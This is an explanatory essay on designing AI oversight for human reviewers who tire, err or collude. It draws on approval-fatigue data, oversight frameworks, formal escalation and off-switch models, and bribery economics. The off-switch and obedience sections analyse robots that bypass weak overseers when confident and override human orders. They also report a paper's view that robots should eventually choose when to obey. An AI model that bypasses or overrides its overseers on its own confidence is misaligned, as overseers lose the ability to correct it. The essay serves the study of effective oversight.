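# Designing AI oversight for human overseers who tire, err or go along with wrongdoing

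## What human oversight asks of the overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person supervises an AI system and can correct or stop it. Many software developers now do this work every day. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, proposes a command, and the developer allows or refuses it at an on-screen prompt. Most of these commands list files or run tests. Suppose the developer has allowed 300 of them since the morning, all harmless. The next one might delete a folder that has no backup, and the prompt will look much the same. The count is invented but realistic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article from Anthropic, which makes one such agent, puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work.

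Many plans for keeping AI systems in check depend on a person clicking to approve an agent's command. That person is an overseer, someone whose job is to review, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. The overseer may be tired by late afternoon, may trust the agent too much to read the command, or may have their own reasons for approving it.

### Forms of oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision by at least one person who can usually influence how the system runs or its effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that people monitor and intervene to reduce risk, and that their oversight works to the extent that harms become rarer or less severe. Oversight also has to be deliberate, which means an organisation must assign the role, train the person and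 give them a place in its procedures.

Approving single actions, as the developer does, puts the person inside the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this arrangement to a gate, since nothing happens until the person consents. Monitoring a running system is more like a switch: the system carries on by default, and the person can break in. The boundary is thin. A machine that waits for approval has a gate, and a machine that allows a few seconds for a veto has a switch, yet they fail in opposite ways. If the person at the gate leaves the room, work stops. If the person at the switch leaves the room, work continues unsupervised. (The gate loses this advantage once the person clicks through without reading.)

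In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) single out monitoring as the hardest part of supervision to do well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision, which divides the work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Developers seem to do little monitoring. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of people who work with software agents, participants rarely watched their agents in real time.

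Reviewing finished work is easier to fit into a workday, but it covers less of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another study of developers, points out that the code change a developer inspects may not show a command the agent ran or a secret it read.

Rating answers for training is the form of oversight furthest from any particular action. People score or compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A careless judgement can therefore affect every later user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how tired users' approvals could enter training as signs of success. Agents would then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and scrutiny would weaken further. They argue this from incentives and do not measure the effect.

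Fast agents make all of these arrangements harder to maintain. Baum, Kiener and their co-authors imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she has delegated very little. If she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she may not learn that the agent has breached a confidence until after the damage is done. Baum and colleagues would have her set rules in advance, including rules for escalation, which means passing a proposed action to a person for a decision. The agent might decline a routine invitation by itself but escalate a journalist's question about unpublished results.

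Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if they are prepared for the task and able to intervene, so a person who clicks "approve" without judgement does not qualify. The broader usage, which counts anyone who holds the job, is more convenient for studying how oversight fails.

### The ideal overseer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that the EDPS believes lead to poor oversight. These include the assumptions that operators know what to do, are able to do it, have the authority to overrule the system, are not swayed by its advice, and mean well. Together, they nearly describe an ideal overseer who is always attentive, competent, unbiased and well-intentioned.

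Nobody fits that description for long, and doing the job makes people fit it less well. In a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which the EDPS quotes at length, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install an automatic system because it does a task better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it does it well. Mitchell and colleagues extend the point to AI agents. People who hand work over get less practice at it, and so become worse at judging it.

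The ideal overseer is still useful as a limiting case, because if a design fails even with such a person in charge, better-rested staff will not fix it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues replace the ideal with conditions that one can check case by case. They assume that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a person needs four things to do this effectively, and that these four are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

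Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, and a button that does not work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option". With a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem.

Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what risk is imminent, and which action would avert it. An overseer can have this knowledge and still be unsure of much else.

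Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability. By this definition, so does a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering.

Fitting intentions are the least technical of the four requirements. The overseer must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. The paper's counterexample is a racist who supervises an admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to make the outcome worse.

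The paper defines moral responsibility as causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, and counts oversight as effective when the overseer has both moral responsibility and fitting intentions. A person hired to watch screens through a shift in which no normal person could stay attentive lacks self-control in the relevant sense, and so is not morally responsible for what they miss, even if they were assigned to catch it. The racist supervisor is fully responsible but lacks fitting intentions, so their oversight is also ineffective.

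What counts as "sufficient" knowledge or "fitting" intentions depends on the setting. Sterz and her co-authors deliberately leave these terms vague and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The conditions therefore make a good checklist, but they are poorly suited to measuring how effective oversight is.

### How overseers fall short

A reviewer without causal power cannot change the outcome, even if they do everything else right. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Lacking causal power may also change how people see their own part in events. *Don't blame me* (2026)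 reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. Outsiders may still blame them. Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system's reputation by taking the blame for its failures.

Fatigue undermines self-control, so an overseer who would recognise a dangerous command at nine in the morning may let it pass at five in the afternoon. One form of fatigue is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals, or respond more slowly, the longer they keep watch. For example, a guard might spot an intruder on the monitors in the first half hour but miss a similar one after an hour. Another is approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise actions less when they have to approve many mostly harmless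 ones, as the developer does.

Inattention can have other sources, though. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone, and they also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to ensure that she kept watch. An observer can't easily tell whether a long, uneventful task has worn down a person's attention or the person has chosen to stop paying attention. The difference matters in the scheme of Sterz and her co-authors because choosing not to pay attention is closer to a failure of intentions.

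Bias distorts epistemic access even when the overseer is alert. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as when a bank clerk refuses a loan because of a score and never opens the file. It can lead to an omission error, a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, such as when a radiologist passes over a shadow that the software did not mark. It can also lead to a commission error, a wrong action taken on the machine's recommendation, such as when a doctor prescribes the recommended drug to a patient whose chart lists an allergy to it. As Sterz and colleagues note, it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system has worked well for a long time, and that is why the rare error gets through. Prejudice can do similar damage without any machine advice, if a reviewer judges a sound application weak because of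 who sent it.

An unbiased person may also lack epistemic access because the AI system knows more than they do. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people judge the work of such systems correctly. For example, a second AI system might mark suspected errors in a long program so that the reviewer can check those places instead of the whole program.

Complicit overseers lack fitting intentions. They see the wrong, or could easily see it, and let it pass or want it. The EDPS counts Robodebt as a case of complicity. This Australian scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS argues that staff had the power and understanding to override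 the system, at least in theory, but that their intentions had come to follow the targets. That reading is open to dispute, because management pressure also held back the Polish advisers, whom the EDPS describes as unable to intervene. Whether a clerk under pressure is powerless or complicit depends on what would have happened to one who refused.

Designers can do less about complicity than about tiredness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work might make good intentions more likely. Sterz and her co-authors also find little in the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, that corresponds to fitting intentions on the overseer's part.

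A single failure can undermine several conditions. In the scheme of Sterz and her co-authors, exhaustion and automation bias each damage epistemic access, self-control and intentions. A tired person takes in less and may stop caring. Someone who relies on a machine for months without mishap can develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness", which is partly a bias and partly a change in the person's aims. It is still useful to distinguish between fatigued, biased and complicit overseers because the remedies differ. A break may restore a fatigued overseer, but it does little for one who trusts the wrong source and nothing for one who wants the harm to happen.

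### What different kinds of evidence can establish

If the developer approves command 301, the log does not show whether the cause was exhaustion, misplaced trust, indifference or an order from above. Measuring the size of the problem also takes some care. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that the overseer stops, so a reviewer who refuses eight dangerous commands out of ten has a catch rate of 80%. A false alarm occurs when the overseer stops something harmless, such as a routine test run. A catch rate means little without the false alarms, since a developer who refuses everything catches every danger and gets no work done. Accuracy is even less informative. If one command in 300 is dangerous, a developer who approves all of them is right 99.7% of the time and has a catch rate of zero.

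A low catch rate alone does not show why overseers miss problems. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the relevant cue has to be available and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A miss can come from a failure at any of these steps.

A formal model starts from a few assumptions about the overseer, such as limited attention, and its results hold for anyone who fits them. Researchers have to observe real people to find out whether they do.

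In an experiment, the researcher plants the errors and so knows exactly what the overseer should have caught. By changing one thing at a time, the researcher can also find out what caused the misses. But experiments are less realistic, because participants usually know that they are in a study and that nothing of theirs is at risk. Usage records show what people do in their own work, often in very large numbers, but usually without any label saying which actions were bad. Anthropic has published both kinds of evidence in making the case for its own automatic checker. In its experiment, 143 of 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command planted in a test environment, and in its usage records, users approve 97% of permission prompts. The approval rate is much weaker evidence of poor oversight than the experiment, because a flawless overseer would also have approved 97% of the prompts if 97%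 of the commands were safe.

Surveys can capture things that logs do not record, such as exhaustion, distress, or the sense that objecting would be pointless. They are a weak guide to performance, because people who miss an error generally do not know they missed it. A case report can show that a failure happened inside an institution, and how pressure, design and individual conduct combined to produce it. Case reports are little help in estimating how often such failures happen, because investigators mostly write up disasters.

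Complicity is the hardest failure to establish with any of these methods. Logs do not record motives, few people admit to indifference on a questionnaire, and researchers can ethically give participants only a mild temptation to let harm through. Much of the evidence therefore comes from case reports, especially from inquiries that can demand documents and testimony.

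## Formal models of limited attention, mistaken judgement and collusion

A designer can learn from a formal model how the best oversight arrangement changes when the overseer tires, errs or takes a bribe, and which facts about people that arrangement depends on. The model cannot measure how many dangerous commands real developers let through.

### Attention as a limited supply

Take the developer who has allowed 300 harmless commands since the morning. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats that developer's attention as a supply that every approval request draws on. In the model a guard, which is a program that scores each proposed action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability r, which depends on l, the number of actions escalated so far:

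r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Each later review lowers r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, by two percentage points until r reaches a floor, r_min, which Turan sets at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 35th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

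Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, to a reviewer with this capacity. The guard escalates all 100, and the dangerous ones arrive at positions 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The reviewer is certain to catch the first three dangerous actions, catches the next three with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and catches each of the last four with probability 0.2. On average, the reviewer catches 5.6 of the ten.

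Now suppose the guard escalates only 45 actions and wrongly lets one dangerous action run. The other nine dangerous actions reach the reviewer at positions 5, 10, 15 and so on to 45. The reviewer is certain to catch the first five and catches the remaining four with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. On average the reviewer stops 8.0 dangerous actions, 2.4 more than before, even though the guard let one through.

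This result depends on both a reviewer who is worn down by harmless requests and a guard that picks out dangerous actions much better than chance. If the guard picked its 45 actions at random, they would include 4.5 dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would catch about 4.1 of them, fewer than under full escalation. In this example, the guard has to include at least seven of the ten dangerous actions in its 45 to beat escalating everything.

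The order of the requests matters too. If the guard could collect all 100 actions and present the riskiest first, a reasonably good guard would put all ten dangerous ones among the first 25, and the reviewer would miss none. Someone reviewing finished work can sort the queue this way, but that usually isn't possible when an agent is waiting for permission to continue.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the others. For each capacity, Turan then looked for the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

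| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more danger than escalating at the best rate. Turan also calculated the policy with the lowest penalty for a reviewer who never errs, counting the worst kind of miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That policy was to escalate almost everything. The two calculations minimise slightly different quantities, but they show how much the choice of policy can depend on assuming an ideal overseer.

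The rates themselves deserve little weight. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to any real reviewer. In the test set, 83 of the 125 actions were labelled dangerous, so a best rate near two thirds is a poor guide to a workday on which nearly every command is harmless. The labels were also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different reviewers, the three agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Turan therefore claims only that safety rises with escalation up to a point and then falls.

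Even the shape depends on how steeply people tire, and the earlier research that Turan credits gives some reason for doubt. This research concerns learning to defer, in which software decides whether an AI system or a human expert should answer each case. Most methods assume that the expert is equally good all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already sent to the expert and learns by trial and error that sending one now makes the expert less reliable later. The simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve to a floor.

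FALCON beat four earlier methods on four image-classification tasks, measured by accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between AI and expert. On one task, the researchers also varied how quickly the expert tired. When the methods had trained on the same fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON led the best rival by 0.8 points with an expert who hardly tired and by 5 points with one who tired quickly.

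The only data from real people in that study came from readers of mammograms, whose recall (the share of relevant cases they found) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. This decline is much slower than Turan's, in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 goes from perfect to 20% within 65 reviews. The difference is large enough to reverse the result of the worked example. If the reviewer's catch rate fell in a straight line from 78% to 66%, escalating all 100 actions would catch 7.2 of the dangerous ones, while escalating the well-chosen 45 would catch 6.8. Approving commands is not much like reading mammograms, so this does not refute Turan, but the case for escalating less depends on how fast reviewers' catch rate falls, which someone has to measure.

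*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) treats capacity as a hard limit instead. Without a limit, a deferral method would send every case to an analyst it found to be better than everyone else. The paper's system estimates how likely each analyst is to err on each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. These analysts do not get worse as they approach their limits, so the gain comes from matching cases to people. A manager could use such a system without knowing anything about fatigue, provided the limits were low enough to keep people fresh.

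### Adding a second reviewer

An organisation that does not trust one reviewer may add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If each misses a dangerous action with probability p, and k is the correlation between their misses, then both miss it with probability

p² + k × p(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous actions (p = 0.3), the pair misses 9% when their errors are independent (k = 0) and 19.5% when their errors correlate at 0.5 (k = 0.5). The second reviewer therefore catches 70% of what the first missed when k is 0, but only 35% when k is 0.5. At k = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

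The 9% figure holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent, and they can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. If a quarter of the dangerous commands are well disguised, and each reviewer misses 90% of those and 10% of the others, each still misses 30% overall, as before. But both reviewers miss the same command 21% of the time, because they tend to fail on the disguised ones, and the correlation between their errors is 0.57. Reading the same AI-written summary, or working at the same late hour, would increase this correlation.

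Double-checking also uses up two people's attention. In the example of 100 actions, the reviewers could be two of Turan's, each with a capacity of 25. If both review all 100, and their errors are independent at every position in the queue, together they catch 6.9 of the ten dangerous actions on average. If one reviews the first 50 and a fresh colleague reviews the other 50, they catch 8.8.

The handover catches more dangerous actions here because every miss in Turan's model comes from fatigue. If each reviewer instead missed 30% of dangerous actions at any hour, the handover would catch seven of ten and independent double-checking would catch 9.1. An organisation therefore needs to know why its reviewers miss things before deciding whether a second person is more useful as a check or as relief. It should also count false alarms, because if either reviewer can block an action and each independently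 refuses 5% of harmless ones, the pair refuses almost 10%.

### When deferring to a fallible person pays

So far the guard has followed fixed instructions, but a more capable AI system might itself weigh whether to ask a person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this choice for a "robot" (any AI system) designed to maximise the benefit to a human. The robot can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and being switched off is worth zero. The human decides on the basis of U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

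Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so without a human to ask, the robot should do nothing and get 0. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, which makes deferring worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An overseer who approves everything makes deferring worth −2, the same as acting at once.

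Most people fall in between. If the overseer approves every good action and catches a share c of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 8(1 − c), which is positive when c is above 25%. An overseer who also refuses a tenth of the good actions by mistake has to catch more than 32.5% of the bad ones. If the possible loss were larger or the action less promising, the overseer would have to be more reliable for deferring to make sense.

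Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about U, and the model includes no penalty for waiting. The proof requires that decision to depend on U. If the human allows actions at a fixed rate regardless of their value, as a person who clicks "approve" without reading does, waiting only mixes the outcomes of acting and doing nothing, so it cannot beat the better of the two.

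For a human who may err, in whatever way, the paper measures the advantage of waiting over the next best option, on the assumption that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as U rises. A correction means the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions track the value of the action. The second is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random. If the human allows bad actions more readily than good ones, as we would expect of an overseer who wants the harm to happen, E[π′] is negative and the robot never gains by waiting.

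The formula also shows a problem with relying on this kind of deference. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning applies to a tired adult. If the odds in the worked example change to 0.8 and 0.2, acting without permission is worth +4. An overseer who wrongly refuses a tenth of the good actions must then catch more than 20% of the bad ones for the robot to do better by asking. A robot that reasons this way will bypass a weak overseer when the robot is confident, even if that confidence is misplaced.

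Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces the value it can deliver, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it must choose between. Their formula also assumes a normal distribution, and their analysis of how much human error matters assumes a particular kind of random error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both assumptions as typically unrealistic. It gives a solution for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, in which the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

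*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about the person giving it orders. In the model, the person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot estimates the person's preferences from the orders given so far, then either follows the latest order or acts on its estimate instead. The researchers compare its results with those of a robot that always obeys.

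If the robot's model of the human is correct, the ideal robot always obeys a perfectly rational human, but with anyone else it can do better by disobeying some orders. The more error-prone the human, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

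These results change if the robot's list of things the human might care about is incomplete. For example, a cleaning robot might assume its owner cares about time and electricity but not noise. If the owner keeps ordering the slow, quiet setting because a baby is asleep, the robot can explain these orders only as mistakes, and it overrides them. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with incomplete lists disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with unnecessary items on their lists obeyed more than necessary but still did well in the long run.

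The researchers also propose that, to detect the problem, the robot obey every order for an initial period while checking how often its own method would have led it to follow a first order. With the estimation method they recommend, this should happen nearly always. If it doesn't, the model of the human is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now.

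This advice suits a human who means well and makes occasional mistakes. Obedience offers no protection against a human who orders harm, a case the model excludes by assuming that the human and the robot share the same goal.

### Learning from a person who makes mistakes

Both robots interpret human decisions using the same model of error, called Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. A person picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is how good the action is for that person and β is the amount of noise. The person nearly always picks the best action when β is close to zero, and picks at random when β is very large.

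When a person chooses between stopping an action and allowing it, the probability of allowing it is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). With β = 2, they allow a slightly harmful action worth −1 about 38% of the time, but allow one worth −20 only about once in 22,000 times. Under this model, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is plausible for someone who is paying attention and knows what each option is worth.

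The formula fits approval fatigue badly. In Anthropic's experiment, the great majority of testers let the planted dangerous command through. No value of β can produce that result, because under the formula the chance of allowing a harmful action never exceeds one half. The formula describes someone who weighs a known harm and sometimes errs, but most of those testers presumably did not realise there was anything to weigh.

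The more general trouble is that bias is not noise. Noise averages out as observations accumulate, while a bias pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose a reviewer compares pairs of answers for training. Answer B is better by one unit, but the reviewer picks A 73% of the time because A appears first on the screen. A learning system that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will conclude that A is better by one unit, which is exactly backwards. A thousand further comparisons will only make it more certain. Randomising the order would fix this, but somebody has to know about the bias first. (Milli and colleagues found that one common estimation method leads to the same actions even if the robot is wrong about β. But this protects only against misjudging how much noise there is.)

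Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could work out both a person's values and the person's errors from behaviour alone. They call whatever turns values into behaviour, including biases and lapses, a "planner". They prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from those values. More observation does not help, because the result holds even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

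A bank clerk who approves every loan application might want all loans granted and be good at getting what they want. The clerk might instead want only sound loans granted but not read the files, or want every loan refused and get every decision backwards. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits the record as well as the others.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not let the observer rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. By this measure, some useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person values nothing and just follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image that reverses both the values and the planner and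 is hardly more complex than the original. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to describe all the particular ways in which people go wrong.

For oversight, this means that no one can tell from an approval log alone, however long, whether an overseer is tired or complicit. Interviews have the same limitation, because what people say about their motives is also behaviour. Yet people often make such distinctions. If a manager moves the clerk to a morning shift and the bad approvals stop, the manager will reasonably conclude that the clerk had been tired. This conclusion assumes that the clerk's values do not change with the time of day. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and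 argue that people share many of them without having learned them from observation. Their theorem is so sweeping because it allows no such assumptions, so anyone who can defend one can infer a good deal more from behaviour.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) trace an evaluator's errors to what the evaluator believes about the AI's behavior. They recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but some evaluators thought it had succeeded and rewarded it, so the training reinforced hovering. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed they were seeing, they could have credited the reward to grasping instead.

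In the mathematical version, each piece of AI behaviour has certain features to some degree, and each feature's weight is how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its weight. The evaluator's rating is calculated the same way, but with the strength the evaluator believes each feature has. A learner that knows the beliefs and the ratings can try to solve for the weights, and then apply them to what the AI system actually did.

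In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator rates code that may contain a security vulnerability. Suppose the evaluator gives a valid program a rating of 4 (the ratings here are invented) without noticing that it has a vulnerability. From this rating, the learner can infer how much the evaluator likes valid code but nothing about vulnerabilities. If the evaluator has not noticed a vulnerability in any other program, every possible weight for vulnerabilities fits the ratings, and the learner might even end up rewarding them. If the evaluator then notices a vulnerability in a similar program and rates it −6, the difference implies a weight of −10 for vulnerabilities. The learner can now work out that the first program was also worth −6, even though the evaluator still thinks it is fine.

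The evaluator therefore doesn't have to catch every vulnerability, as long as they recognise vulnerabilities often enough for their feedback to reveal how much they mind them. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true values whenever the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the examples to separate all the features that matter. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, where evaluators will certainly miss things.

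However, the learner has to know what the evaluator believes. The paper relaxes this requirement somewhat by allowing a broader model of the evaluator, provided that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can and that the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but does not test the idea. A tiring evaluator would complicate it, because the same code might produce different beliefs in the morning and in the late afternoon. The approach also assumes that ratings are honest. If an evaluator sees the vulnerability and rates the program highly anyway, the learner will infer that vulnerabilities are desirable. That may be true for this evaluator, but probably not for the organisation that hired them.

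### Overseers who can be bought

Economists have long studied what happens when a supervisor's interests differ from the employer's. Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled an organisation in which a principal owns the enterprise, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof of something the agent wants hidden, such as that good results came from easy conditions rather than hard work. The supervisor can show the proof to the principal or claim to have found nothing, and the agent can offer to pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

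Tirole found that the principal can do no better than to choose contracts that leave the supervisor and agent nothing to gain from a secret deal. Bribery therefore never occurs in the model, but preventing it is costly because the principal has to reward the supervisor for reporting and may also weaken the agent's incentives so that the agent has less to hide.

Suppose hiding a fault is worth 100 to the overseen party, and 30% of any bribe is lost because it has to be disguised. The overseen party will pay at most 100, so at most 70 reaches the overseer. A reward of 70 for reporting the fault is therefore enough to keep the overseer honest. An expected penalty of 70 for hiding it works equally well. If an audit would expose the cover-up one time in ten, the penalty has to be 700. A reward and a penalty can also be combined, provided that the reward and the expected penalty add up to at least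 70.

The organisation could instead make bribes harder to pay. If 60% of a bribe went to waste, a reward of 40 would be enough. Rules against gifts and against reviewers joining the companies they review have this effect. So does changing who chooses and pays the inspector, which researchers tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Whether these measures are worthwhile depends on the harm. A principal who loses 1,000 from each hidden fault should pay 70 to learn of it, but one who loses 50 would save money by leaving it hidden. Leaving faults hidden can be dangerous when the harm falls on outsiders, because the principal has no financial reason to count it.

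The overseen party could be the product team that wants a model released on schedule, as well as the AI system, and the "bribe" could be a good performance review or an easier week. This makes the value of 100 hard to estimate, and it means an overseer may go along with wrongdoing without receiving anything that looks like a bribe.

Rewards for reporting are safe in Tirole's model because the supervisor can conceal proof but cannot forge it. If an overseer could invent faults, a reward of 70 for each would encourage false reports, and the overseer could also extort money by threatening to file one. Paying for a reviewer's opinion that an answer was "misleading" would therefore be riskier than paying for a log showing that an agent deleted a folder, because only the log is proof in the model's sense.

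A second overseer can help against collusion. If two people both hold proof of the fault, the overseen party has to bribe both of them. Its 100 can deliver at most 70 in total, so a reward of 35 each is enough to make their silence unaffordable. This works even if the two always notice the same faults, though the second overseer would then be useless against honest error.

These models assume that the principal wants to know about errors. In the Robodebt scheme, the pressure on staff to skip proper review came from above. In Tirole's model, the principal would have paid those staff to report errors. An employer that prefers not to hear about errors will not offer that reward, so the remedy has to come from someone outside the organisation.

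## Laboratory studies of long watches and rare events

Whether a tired reviewer should see fewer requests depends on how fast the reviewer's catch rate falls. Psychologists have measured such declines since the 1940s, but in tasks much simpler than approving an agent's commands, such as watching a dial or looking for a letter T on a screen.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists call a caught target a hit, so their hit rate is the catch rate. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates two reasons this rate might fall.

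The theory assumes that every item gives the observer some impression of danger. Dangerous items give stronger impressions on average than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports the item as dangerous.

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 harmless commands and 100 dangerous ones. The harmless commands give impressions that average 0 and the dangerous ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution. In the morning the reviewer refuses anything above 1. By the afternoon, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous commands, which could happen in either of these ways:

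| | Sensitivity (d′) | Refuses anything above | Dangerous commands caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2 | 1 | 84 | 159 |
| Afternoon, stricter criterion | 2 | 2 | 50 | 23 |
| Afternoon, lower sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 50 | 159 |

Only the false alarms distinguish the two afternoons. A reviewer with a stricter criterion can still tell the commands apart as well as before but needs more evidence before raising an alarm, so a reminder of the consequences of a miss might help. If sensitivity has fallen instead, the same reminder would mostly produce more false alarms, and the reviewer needs a rest or a clearer display.

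### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, the operators were well trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they were missing submarines.

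In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth built and reported in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 moves. Some watched for two hours without a break. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

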